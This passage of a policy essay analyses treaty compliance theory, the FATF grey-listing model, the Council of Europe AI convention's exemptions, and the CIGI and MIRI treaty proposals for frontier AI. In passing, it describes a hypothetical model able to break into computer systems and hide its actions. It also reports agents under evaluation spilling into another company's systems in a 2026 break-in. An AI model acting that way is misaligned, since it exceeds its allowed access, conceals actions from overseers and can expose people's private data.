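If this is right, most breaches are not deliberate. Chayes and Chayes name three causes: unclear treaty language, states that lack the capacity to comply, and social or economic changes outside a government's control. They recommend clearer ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and openness about what each party is doing. *International Environmental Treaty Enforcement* (2006) quotes their view that trying to write deterrent sanctions into treaties is "largely a waste of time".

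These causes would matter for AI. Many governments have no staff who could test an advanced model, and the meaning of "frontier" shifts every few months. But the states that could do the most damage by cheating have the best engineers and lawyers, and training them would not remove their reasons to cheat. These causes also fail to explain some breaches. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution had clear wording that no party disputed, and the parties had enough time to meet their targets. Some still missed them, and parties with more political capacity did no better.

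Chayes and Chayes also warn that compliance and success are different things. Members of the whaling convention stayed within their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. An AI treaty with a generous limit on training compute could likewise achieve full compliance without preventing anything.

### The selection problem

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that states usually comply with treaties but deny that this shows enforcement to be unnecessary. They give the example of a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose their treaties, and they seldom spend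 years negotiating one that they expect everyone to break.

Treaty compliance rates have a selection problem, because the states in a treaty and the duties it contains are not a random sample. A high rate could mean that states will honour almost any commitment, or that they make only easy ones. Downs and colleagues therefore look at an agreement's depth, which they define as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

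They then argue that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Suppose that two countries would both gain from cutting tariffs, but each would gain even more by keeping its own tariff high while the other cut. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. Let *B* be what a country gains in each period when both keep the treaty, and *C* the extra amount it gains by cheating for one period before the other country reacts. The other country then suspends the treaty for *n* periods, and the cheat loses *B* each time. If countries value each period at a fraction *d* of the one before, cheating does not pay as long as

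*C* ≤ *B*(*d* + *d*² + … + *dⁿ*)

In the simplest form of the calculation, with *d* at 0.95, suspending the treaty for two periods deters cheating that would gain up to about 1.85 times *B*. Suspending it forever deters gains of up to 19 times *B*. In Downs and colleagues' example, tariffs start at 100%, and a treaty that cuts them by 5% needs the threat of two periods of punishment. Even permanent punishment can sustain a cut of no more than about 37%, because deeper cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the treaty's benefits.

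The punishment can also be a refusal to cooperate on another issue, or a penalty under a powerful country's domestic law, as long as the cheat expects to lose at least as much as it gains.

This model depends on the cheat still being vulnerable later, which is less certain with AI. If a state trained a forbidden model and gained a lasting military or economic lead, the others might have nothing left to threaten it with, and no value of *n* would be large enough. A treaty against that kind of breach would have to work mainly by catching the training run before it finished.

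Downs and colleagues find support for their argument in several treaties. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze American and Soviet land-based missile launchers at existing levels and let the number of submarine missiles rise. SALT II allowed total nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%. They also note that most of the cuts in emissions came before the Montreal Protocol on ozone was ratified. In world trade, where commitments did become much deeper, enforcement grew as well. Either side in a dispute could veto a ruling under the old rules, but a World Trade Organization (WTO) ruling stands unless every member rejects it.

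States also sometimes break a clear rule on purpose, as they did under the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the major navies between the world wars. The treaty let countries convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American carriers came closer to 36,000. A Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%, which ambiguity and lack of capacity do not explain. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about.

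Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Companies may have cut their ozone-damaging emissions early because they expected a treaty, in which case the negotiations caused the cuts. Arms control also produced a few deep agreements without formal penalties. Downs and colleagues suggest that these owed much to the collapse of the Soviet system. That explanation does not fit the treaty on intermediate-range missiles well, since the American and Soviet governments signed it in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. Downs and colleagues also concede that their argument fails if situations resembling a prisoners' dilemma are rare, which is hard to establish.

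Statistical studies have not settled the question either. Under Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, members promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign transactions. Countries that accept the article are less likely to impose such restrictions, and Beth Simmons argued in 2000 that the legal commitment was a cause. Jana von Stein replied that these countries already differed from the rest, including in ways that researchers cannot observe. In their answer, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Simmons and Daniel Hopkins granted that selection bias is a problem but disputed von Stein's statistical method. They also argued that a treaty can both screen and constrain, since a state may join because it already intends to comply and then find it harder to stop complying.

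### What 224 evaluations found

The broadest evidence comes from a review that Steven Hoffman and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman describes how his team searched 11 databases over ten years, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects. *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, the protocol the team published beforehand, lists comparisons by policy field and by enforcement mechanism among the planned analyses, so the researchers did not choose these categories after seeing the results.

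A comparison of findings, converted to a common statistical scale, covered treaties in six fields: the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance. Only those on trade and finance measurably achieved what their makers intended. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* adds that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was even associated with lower rates of child labour.

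The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including more child labour. The researchers suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties to win diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for ignoring them. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports conflicting results for the Convention against Torture. One study found that signatories were less likely to torture a year after signing, and another found that they were more likely to.

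The team also found that, outside trade and finance, treaties with enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, were associated with better results. It found no such association for complaint, oversight or transparency procedures. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that a new treaty outside trade and finance is unlikely to be worth the effort unless it includes enforcement.

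This advice rests on very few cases. Down To Earth gives the numbers:

| Field | Treaties evaluated | Treaties with enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 |
| Environment | 5 | 2 |
| Human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security | 28 | 0 |

The finding about enforcement outside trade and finance therefore depends on two environmental treaties out of 33. It agrees with what Downs and colleagues predicted, but two treaties can differ from the other 31 in many ways. The review also included no security treaty with enforcement, and a treaty on dangerous AI models would probably resemble a security treaty more than any other kind.

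The design has other limits. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that treaties in several fields may have worked but not been studied well enough to show it. Almost every country belongs to the children's convention, so researchers have hardly any non-members for comparison. Selection can also distort the results in either direction. Countries that were already opening their markets may have joined trade agreements, which would make those agreements look effective. Countries with worsening problems may have signed treaties on them, which would make those treaties look harmful.

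The review covered only treaties, which is its most important limitation for choosing between a treaty and advice. It found that many binding agreements had no measurable effect, but this does not show that non-binding agreements on the same subjects would have done better.

Its findings on timing bear more directly on legal force. Studies that measured from signature found the largest effects, those that measured from ratification found much smaller ones, and those that measured from entry into force found none. A treaty's duties become binding at entry into force, so this pattern suggests that negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the legal duty does. The pattern could also arise because governments often change their laws in order to ratify, and a study that starts at entry into force would miss those changes.

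The review also found measurable effects from treaties negotiated through smaller economic bodies such as the OECD, but not from those negotiated through the larger UN agencies. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that negotiators weaken the text as they accommodate more countries. But the economic bodies also handle most of the trade treaties, so a treaty's subject may explain more of the difference than the number of countries negotiating it.

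Trade agreements are easier to enforce for reasons that have little to do with drafting. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that they exchange benefits, so a member that loses market access has a direct reason to complain and benefits of its own to withhold in return. A government gains little when another state treats its own citizens better, so human rights bodies rely on reports and individual complaints. One state's breach of a disarmament treaty can endanger everyone, so those treaties use independent inspection.

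AI raises problems of all three kinds. Rules on selling AI services across borders would resemble trade rules. Limits on a government's surveillance of its own people would resemble human rights duties, and foreign governments would have little reason to enforce them. A ban on training models that could escape human control would resemble disarmament. A single convention covering all three would need different arrangements for each.

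The International Health Regulations are binding, but without such arrangements, states mainly assess their own readiness for epidemics. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* reports that critics routinely question these self-assessments because governments can manipulate them, and that the outside evaluations meant to help are voluntary. During past emergencies, some states refused to share data or medical supplies.

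### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) provides the best example of rules changing behaviour without legal force. The G7 governments set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later took on the financing of terrorism. No treaty obliges countries to follow its forty recommendations, but most have promised to do so, and many have rewritten their banking and criminal laws as a result.

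The process starts with a peer review, in which experts from other countries examine a country's laws, interview officials and bankers on site, and publish ratings of the rules and how well they work. A country with poor results gets time to improve. If it doesn't improve enough, the FATF can put it on a public list of countries under increased monitoring, widely called the grey list, with a plan of what it must do to get off. The most serious cases, such as North Korea and Iran, go on a second list, the blacklist, and the FATF can ask its members to take countermeasures against them.

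The FATF cannot fine anyone. Most of the pressure comes from banks and investors, who treat a listing as a warning of risk. They ask customers in the listed country for more documents, delay payments or stop doing business there. Julia Morse found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that listing made countries quicker to outlaw terrorist financing in line with the FATF's standards.

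Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, in the International Monetary Fund working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), estimated that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. They studied emerging and developing economies, so the figure is weak evidence about rich ones. The estimate also faces the selection problem, because the FATF lists countries with weak controls, and investors may have been leaving because of those same weaknesses. Statistical methods can reduce this problem but cannot remove it.

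Pakistan completed two action plans, with 34 items between them, to get off the Financial Action Task Force's grey list, where it had been from June 2018 to October 2022. Few treaties have led a reluctant state to make such detailed reforms.

However, the FATF's success depends partly on binding law. Its recommendations are not legally binding themselves, but they include joining several conventions that are, such as those on drug trafficking and terrorist financing. Countries also turn the standards into national law, and a bank that ignores a listing can face penalties from its own regulator.

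### Whether an AI list could work

Like the FATF, an AI body could in principle publish standards, review how each country supervises its developers, and list the countries that fall short. It would need several conditions that the FATF has, and AI meets some of them better than others.

- A standard that assessors can apply. An assessor can check whether a country has made terrorist financing a crime. Experts do not yet agree on a test that would establish that a model is safe. They could more easily assess whether a country has an AI regulator with the power to demand documents.
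- Access to the evidence. FATF assessors get it because countries cooperate with the reviews. An AI assessor would need secrets that companies guard even from one another.
- Businesses with a reason to act on the list. Banks fear fines and losing access to the dollar. The nearest equivalents in AI are chip makers and cloud providers, which control the hardware that developers need. Today they have little reason to turn away a paying customer because an advisory body disapproves of its government. National laws would have to supply one.
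- A target that needs the outside world. A country that hosts data centres full of imported chips would be exposed. The United States and China, where most leading developers are based, would be much less so. The FATF has listed sizeable economies, including Turkey and South Africa, but never either of these two.
- Enough time. Pakistan spent more than four years on the grey list. That pace suits the reform of a banking system. A developer could release several generations of models before a similar process ended.

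A list would probably work best against a country that tried to attract developers with weak rules, because it would depend on foreign chips, customers and investment. A list would do least against a race between the two leading powers. To restrain that race, each power would have to believe it could detect a breach by the other in time and penalise it. A treaty could create the necessary inspections and penalties, but only if both powers accepted them, since neither an advisory body nor a majority of other states could impose them.

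### Choosing the form

Whether a commitment should be binding depends more on what it requires states to do than on its subject, so states could reasonably put some AI commitments in a treaty and leave others as advice. The examples below apply the evidence to duties negotiators might consider.

| Situation | What to choose | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Every state gains by doing what the others do | Advice is enough, since a state that departs from it mostly hurts itself | Common definitions and formats for test results |
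| The science changes faster than states can ratify | Advice for the details, with a treaty only for the duty to consider them | Methods for testing dangerous capabilities |
| States want to comply but lack skills or money | Advice backed by practical help; a treaty adds something if it secures the funding | Training for new AI regulators |
| A state depends on markets or supplies that others control | Advice with peer review and public listing, if national laws make suppliers act on the list | A country that offers developers weak rules |
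| A later government or a company is likely to contest the duty | A treaty, which gives officials a legal basis and makes leaving a formal act | A requirement that developers report large training runs |
| Each state would gain by cheating, but others could detect it in time and respond | A treaty with verification and enforcement | A limit on training the most dangerous models |
| Each state would gain by cheating, and nobody could detect it or respond | A treaty adds little, and may give credit to states that do not mean to comply | A ban on secret military models, without inspections |

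## What the first binding AI treaty requires

The Council of Europe's AI convention is a good test of what legal force alone achieves. It will bind the states that join, but most of its duties are imprecise, no inspector will check compliance, and it sets no penalty for a breach. It requires a fair amount from governments that use AI themselves and much less from governments whose companies build it.

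The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states. It is separate from the EU, but includes all 27 EU countries. Its members negotiated the convention with the EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. China, India and Russia did not take part. The convention, whose full title also names human rights, democracy and the rule of law, opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024).

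### A treaty without parties

The convention does not bind anyone yet. It enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but its ratification does not count towards the three because the EU is not a member. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June (Council of Europe, 2026). In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still showed 21 signatories, one ratification and no date for entry into force. If the fifth ratification came in December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

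The treaty's records contradict reports on some websites that it is already in force. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024), for example, lists the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the states that had ratified, and gives 1 November 2025 as the starting date. According to the records, the United Kingdom and Norway have only signed, and France has not signed individually because the EU signed on behalf of its members.

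The three ratifications by members may be hard to get. In *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), the Council of the European Union concluded that the convention overlaps so much with EU law that only the Union should join, and not its member states. This rules out the countries that Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study for the Global Public Policy Institute, had expected to be the largest group of early ratifiers. The three must therefore come from the 19 members outside the EU, 15 of which have signed, including Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

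The EU wants 27 votes in the conference of the parties, one for each member state. If it fails to get them, the European Commission should propose that the member states join the convention as well. This fallback cannot solve this problem, because the parties will settle the voting rules only after the convention has entered into force.

### What the convention leaves out

Article 2 takes its definition of AI from the OECD, so it covers a broad range of technology. Article 3 limits the convention's scope according to who is using the AI and for what. The full convention applies to public authorities, from ministries to town councils, and to private actors working on their behalf. It covers AI systems from design to retirement.

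National security is the most contested exclusion. A party need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", whoever carries them out, although these activities must still respect international law. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) tries to keep the exclusion narrow. The convention still covers the civilian uses of a system that also has security uses, and it covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. But it creates no body that could rule on whether a government had applied the exclusion too broadly.

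The convention does not cover national defence. The drafters copied this exclusion from the Council of Europe's Statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work. States that wanted a treaty on military AI would therefore have to negotiate it through a different organisation.

The convention also exempts research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. According to the explanatory report, once a system is available, its design and development should in principle comply too, but by then the developer has already made the most important choices.

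### The choice over private companies

For companies that are not working for the state, Article 3 requires each party only to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. Each party must declare how it will do so, either when it signs or when it ratifies. It can apply the convention's main chapters to companies, including those on remedies and risk management, or it can take "other appropriate measures". Only three signatories have made a declaration so far:

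| Signatory | What it declared about private companies |
|---|---|
| Norway | It will apply the main chapters to them |
| EU | It will apply the main chapters to companies that sell or use AI in the EU, through its AI Act |
| Ukraine | It will take "other appropriate measures", which it does not specify |

The EU and Ukraine would therefore have different duties under the same treaty. Suppose a bank in each place uses AI to decide who gets a loan. The EU would have to make sure the bank's customers could get enough information to contest a decision that significantly affected their rights, and could complain to an authority. Ukraine, if it ratifies, would have to address the risks in some way. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, voluntary measures can be enough, so a code of conduct for banks might satisfy this duty.

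Ukraine's government seems to read the convention as a set of principles for AI in the public sector. The Ukrainian News Agency's *Ukraine joins Council of Europe convention on AI* (2025) describes it that way, citing the digital ministry. The Gaze's *Ukraine Signs Council of Europe's Groundbreaking AI Convention* predicts that it will influence private companies only indirectly.

The EU's stricter declaration adds less than it appears to, since the AI Act applies to companies with or without the convention. The Council of the European Union specified that the Union would carry out the convention exclusively through the Act and other EU law. The main new effect would be to make those laws harder for the EU to weaken, because doing so could put it in breach of a treaty. Even this protection is weak, because a party may amend its declaration at any time and nothing in the text stops it from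 switching to the looser option. The drafters expected governments to move toward the stricter option as their approach to regulating companies developed.

Article 34 bans all reservations except one for federal states, but a government can still use a declaration to narrow its duties over companies about as far as a reservation would.

### What each party must put in place

The duties that apply in full to the public sector are more substantial. The table lists the main ones and how much discretion each leaves to the party.

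| Duty | What the party must provide | What the party decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 16) | Measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, with monitoring and written records | When testing before first use is "appropriate" |
| Remedies (Article 14) | Records on systems that could significantly affect human rights, enough information for people to contest decisions, and a way to complain | Which effects are significant, and when AI has "substantially informed" a decision |
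| Procedural safeguards (Article 15) | Effective guarantees for people whose rights a system significantly affects | What form they take; the explanatory report suggests human review |
| Oversight (Article 26) | At least one independent, impartial body with the powers, expertise and resources it needs | Whether to create a body or use an existing one |
| Reporting (Article 24) | A report to the conference of the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that | How it describes its own record, within a format that the conference sets |

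Many of these articles require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures. The drafters chose this phrase so that existing laws could count, and the explanatory report adds that measures can include guidance with no legal force. A country with good laws on data protection and discrimination might therefore comply by changing very little. For such a country, the convention is shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense of the word. It could be deeper for a country with few such laws, if it joined.

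Article 16 also requires each party to assess whether to suspend or ban uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could fulfil what looks like the boldest duty by making this assessment, even if it banned nothing.

The oversight body must be independent, but the explanatory report allows oversight to sit within a government body that assesses or supervises AI, provided it has enough distance from the people it oversees. An outsider could still check whether a state had named an oversight body, opened a complaints procedure and filed its report on time. These are among the few requirements that a party could clearly fail to meet.

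To make assessments more consistent, the Council of Europe developed a method called HUDERIA with the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre. Officials use it to examine a system's effects on rights and democratic institutions, and to record and reduce the risks. Hoxtell reports that about 100 people from 30 countries attended a training course on it in June 2025. Ukraine's digital ministry plans to introduce it, but the method is voluntary even for parties to the treaty.

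### What happens to a party that does nothing

A state that ratifies the convention would breach it by having no effective oversight body or by missing the two-year deadline for its report. Passing no new law might not be a breach, since existing laws can count.

The matter could then go to the conference of the parties, which has no fixed timetable and meets when the Council of Europe's Secretary General thinks it necessary, or when a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers asks for a meeting. The Council of Europe's secretariat assists the parties, but the convention gives it no power to demand documents or investigate. The conference can make non-binding recommendations, although according to the explanatory report, parties are expected to take them into account in good faith.

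Another party could start a dispute, and Article 29 would then require the two sides to negotiate or choose some other peaceful means. It names no court or arbitrator that either could use without the other's agreement. As with other human rights treaties, few foreign governments would have much reason to start a dispute. The usual self-help remedies would also fit poorly, because a state that suspended its own duties in response would mostly be removing protection from people at home.

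The conference's one sanction is to restrict a party's participation in its work. It can use this only against a state that the Council of Europe has expelled for a serious violation of its Statute, or a non-member state with which the organisation has cut relations on similar grounds. Ignoring the AI convention is not by itself grounds for the sanction. Any party can also leave the convention on three months' notice.

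Pressure from domestic courts is more realistic. Hoxtell expects judges to use the convention as a benchmark when they apply existing human rights law, and suggests that the European Court of Human Rights could do the same. A person harmed by a public AI system might therefore win a case under the older European Convention on Human Rights, with the AI convention supporting the argument. This would not help people in Canada, Japan or the United States, which are outside that court's jurisdiction.

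Reporting could also create pressure if the conference demanded detail. Hoxtell thinks extensive disclosure might become one of the convention's most tangible contributions, but could also deter states that have not yet joined. The parties must adopt their rules of procedure by consensus within a year of entry into force, so a single state could block demanding rules by continuing to object.

### How the exemptions came about

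Hoxtell's study draws on seven interviews, some with participants in the negotiations, and shows that the two main exemptions came from opposite sides.

The United States wanted the convention to cover only AI used by governments and their contractors. Congress had not passed a general AI law, and the Biden administration did not want to promise what it lacked the authority to deliver. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported this position. The European Commission wanted the convention to cover companies by default but let each state exempt them. The United States largely prevailed, but the Commission won the requirement that each party declare what it will do about companies.

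The two proposals were more alike than one would expect from the argument over them, since both would have let a government exempt its companies. Under the Commission's version, however, the government would have had to exempt them openly from a human rights treaty. Hoxtell notes that the United States avoided that embarrassment under the final text.

The roles were reversed on national security, which American negotiators wanted the convention to cover. They reasoned that governments that abuse human rights, such as China's, could then join only by accepting limits on their security services. EU governments regard national security as their own responsibility, had already secured an exclusion for it in the AI Act, and gave the Commission no mandate to negotiate on it. The United States eventually gave way, but civil society groups secured a condition that exempt security activities must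 respect international law.

Those groups argue that the exemptions badly weakened the convention. In their view, most of the risks come from how companies design and use AI, so a treaty that lets governments regulate companies lightly misses the main problem. Hoxtell agrees that the gaps lie where AI most threatens people's rights. The companies' behaviour supports this, as their attendance at plenary meetings fell considerably after a consolidated draft appeared in July 2023, which suggests that they no longer saw much to fear. Part of the reason may be that companies in Europe already expected to face the AI Act.

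Supporters of the exemptions argue that they brought in states that would have refused a stricter text. Germany, France and several other EU countries thought broad participation more important than ambitious wording, knowing that the AI Act would protect people at home anyway. All four governments that resisted duties over companies later signed. Chile, Brazil, Ghana, South Korea and others have shown interest in becoming observers. Supporters also point to the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, which rests on broad principles and gained influence far beyond Europe.

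So far, the exemption for national security has achieved more than the leeway over companies. The EU could hardly have joined without the exemption, and it is the only signatory to have ratified. The leeway over companies has brought signatures from Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, but none of them has ratified, and Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. Those governments may still ratify, but for now the negotiators have conceded the leeway without gaining the wider reach they wanted.

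The convention is also harder to join than its supporters imply. Hoxtell describes it as open to any state, but under Article 31, a state that is outside the Council of Europe and took no part in the negotiations can join only after the convention enters into force, and only if every existing party consents to inviting it. Brazil or Ghana would have to wait until then, and any single party could block an invitation to China.

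### A welfare agency that uses AI

Suppose the convention is in force and a party's welfare agency hires a company to build an AI system that flags suspicious benefit claims. Officials rely largely on its warnings when they suspend payments, and they mistakenly cut off a woman's income.

The convention covers the whole arrangement because the company is acting for a public authority. Before the launch, the state should have had measures in place to assess the risks, including discrimination, and to test the system where appropriate. It would also need to make sure someone kept records on the system and monitored its effects.

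Once the payments stop, the state has to make sure the woman can get enough information to contest the decision and can complain to an authority with a real chance of being heard. A sensible safeguard would be a review by an official with the competence and authority to overrule the system. The oversight body must have the powers and resources to investigate cases like hers.

The agency could argue that the system only assisted its staff and did not "substantially inform" the decision. The state has discretion over what that phrase means, but the argument would be weak here because officials relied heavily on the warnings. If the state refused to help, the woman could not complain to the conference of the parties. She would have to rely on national courts, and perhaps on the European Court of Human Rights.

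The convention would require little more of governments that already give people good rights of appeal, but it would create a duty for other governments that lawyers and journalists could cite.

### A company with a dangerous frontier model

Suppose a company in the same country has trained a frontier model but not released it. The company's own tests suggest that the model can break into computer systems and hide what it is doing.

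What the state owes depends on the stage the model has reached and on the declaration the state has made:

| Stage | If the state applies the main chapters to companies | If it chose "other appropriate measures" |
|---|---|---|
| Training and contained testing | Exempt as research | Exempt as research |
| Testing that could interfere with people's rights | Risk management and oversight | Address the risks, possibly through a voluntary code |
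| Public release | Risk management, testing "where appropriate", remedies and oversight | Address the risks, possibly through a voluntary code |
| Use to protect national security | No duty under the convention | No duty under the convention |
| Military use | Outside the convention | Outside the convention |

The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 shows how the research exemption could fail to apply. OpenAI was still evaluating the agents involved, but a test that can spill into another company's systems could expose private data and so interfere with human rights. In a country that is party to the convention, that risk would probably have brought the testing within the convention's scope. But a government might learn of the risk only after the break-in, because the convention does not require developers to tell anyone about a dangerous test in advance.

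It is also unclear whether a model used only by the company's own staff is "available for use". If it is not, a developer could rely on a powerful model internally for months while the state treated it as research.

The convention does not require a licence, set a limit on training compute or a deadline for reporting incidents, or oblige a state to stop a training run. A state could do all of these things under its own law, and Article 22 lets it give more protection than the convention requires. The preamble (Council of Europe, 2024) also allows for further instruments on specific issues, so the parties could in principle negotiate a protocol on frontier models.

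One duty does cover the unreleased model. Article 25 requires parties to exchange information about significant effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including risks that arise in research, and the research exemption does not remove this duty. A government that knew about the company's test results might therefore have to warn the other parties. But it has to share information only "as appropriate", and the convention gives it no new power to obtain the results from the company.

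## Drafting duties that can be checked and updated

A government can comply with the Council of Europe's convention while doing almost nothing about a dangerous model that a company has trained but not released. To close that gap, a new convention, such as the one Singapore has asked the UN to explore, would have to specify which risks, systems and organisations it covers, what each party must do, and how the rules will change. Poor drafting could produce a binding duty that nobody can check, or a limit that is strict when the treaty is signed but useless by the time it enters into force.

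### Two complete proposals

*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a study of whether a framework convention would suit AI, notes that very few proposals for governing AI have discussed treaty design. Two proposals that discuss it take opposite approaches.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposes a convention that would state objectives and principles, create a conference of the parties, and leave most other matters to protocols. It sketches nine possible protocols, on subjects from access to AI tools to military use, and recommends negotiating the one on public safety early.

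That protocol could contain three main duties. A state must not let anyone under its effective control develop or use a system that poses an unacceptable risk to global public safety, unless the international community has authorised it. It must enforce common standards, for instance on developers and on the companies that supply computing power. And it must cooperate fully with verification. The restrictions would depend on how risky a system is:

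| Assessed risk | Rule in the CIGI proposal |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No common restrictions |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence, which national authorities could issue under global standards |
| Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory may develop and run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until better safeguards lower the risk |

Five institutions would run this scheme. A council would make the political decisions, including where to set the boundaries between tiers. A scientific commission would assess the risk of different types of system, and an agency would write the licensing standards and monitor compliance. The joint laboratory would do the work that is too risky to license, and an adjudicator would settle disputes.

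Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, offer a narrower and much stricter text. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Their aim is to stop anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it can be done safely, which they think could take decades. The draft has precise limits from the start:

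- It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither.
- Nobody may keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.
- It restricts research that advances toward superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify.

An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Parties could use export controls, sanctions and visa bans against states that did not join or that cheated. They could also disrupt a superintelligence project if necessary.

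People could keep using existing AI, but developers could only train new models well below the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that training two openly available models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took about four and five times the maximum permitted compute, respectively.

Both proposals face serious objections, several of them raised by their own proponents. Cass-Beggs and colleagues concede that methods for assessing a model's risk are in their infancy, and that states would need incentives to join institutions that hold back their own industries. They also ask whether anyone can obtain adequate assurance of safety for an unprecedented technology. Their central duty depends on the word "unacceptable", so no state could clearly be in breach until the council has set a boundary and somebody has determined that a particular model crosses it. Support for the joint laboratory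 would also be hard to win, because leading companies would have to leave their most valuable work to a shared institution.

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets through verification, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider a race to superintelligence more dangerous, so a government that thinks the danger is much smaller has little reason to agree. They also acknowledge that the political will does not exist yet. Other countries might resent limits that a council of two rivals could change without them.

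### Starting general or starting detailed

The CIGI plan follows the model of the ozone treaties and has the same weakness, since a state can join the convention and decline the protocols. To save time, Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest, the convention might create only the conference of the parties and leave all other institutions to later protocols. The convention would not restrain any developer until the safety protocol was in force.

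Drafters can prevent states from joining a convention while declining all of its protocols. The 1976 Barcelona Convention on pollution in the Mediterranean requires each state that joins to also join at least one protocol. An AI convention could go further and require every party to accept the safety protocol.

A detailed treaty lets each government see the whole bargain before it signs. This matters most to the United States and China, since neither would want to open its data centres before knowing what the other had accepted. But every number in the treaty gives somebody a reason to refuse. The two plans differ more in what triggers a duty than in timing, because Scher and colleagues also describe a staged route to their final agreement. Duties depend on a risk assessment in CIGI's plan and on a count of operations and chips in MIRI's.

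If one developer could undo everyone else's restraint, optional protocols are the weakest part of the framework model. The core duty and the power to inspect belong in the text that every party ratifies. The numbers can go in an annex that the parties can change more easily.

### Choosing the risks, the systems and the actors

A first binding agreement should probably cover few risks, because each additional one may need its own enforcement method and gives negotiators more to disagree about. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would begin with weaponisation and loss of human control, because the harm could be catastrophic, could come within a few years, and would be against every society's interests. MIRI's draft concentrates on loss of control, although MIRI thinks a halt would also reduce other dangers, such as misuse.

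To know whether a treaty covers its next model, a company needs a threshold it can check before work begins, such as a number of operations or chips. It cannot tell from a rule on "AI that could escape human control", which names a risk without specifying the systems covered.

Both proposals cover the development of AI as well as its use, which avoids the Council of Europe's research exemption. CIGI's list puts military use in a separate possible protocol, but if the safety protocol exempted defence ministries altogether, a government could move a prohibited training run into a military laboratory. A narrower exemption would let armed forces decide how to use permitted models while still applying the limits on training to everyone.

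States would also have to decide which companies to regulate. A rule that covers only developers depends heavily on what they report about themselves. Covering cloud providers and data centre owners as well would let a regulator compare two sets of records, so a developer would need another company's help to hide a training run.

### Tanker equipment and oil discharges

The wording of a duty can matter as much as the penalty behind it, as efforts to stop oil pollution from tankers have shown. After delivering their cargo, tankers traditionally filled some of their empty tanks with seawater for stability, then pumped the oily water overboard before loading again. International rules limited how much oil operators could discharge, at one time to 60 litres per nautical mile. They also required owners to install equipment, such as separate ballast tanks that never hold oil.

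In *Regime design matters*, Mitchell (1994) compared compliance with the two kinds of rule and found it much higher for the equipment rule. Both rules applied to the same countries over the same period, and both gave companies strong economic reasons to cheat, so Mitchell attributes the difference to the design of the rules. This is stronger evidence than most comparisons between treaties offer, because states choosing an easier treaty cannot explain the result.

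An illegal discharge happens at sea, often at night, and an inspector who finds an oil slick still has to connect it to a ship. A ballast tank is part of the ship, so an inspector can look for it in any port, and an owner cannot add or remove it between visits. In a companion article, Mitchell (1994) explains that the successful rules coerced compliance by preventing most violations. A ship with separate ballast tanks has much less oily water to discharge.

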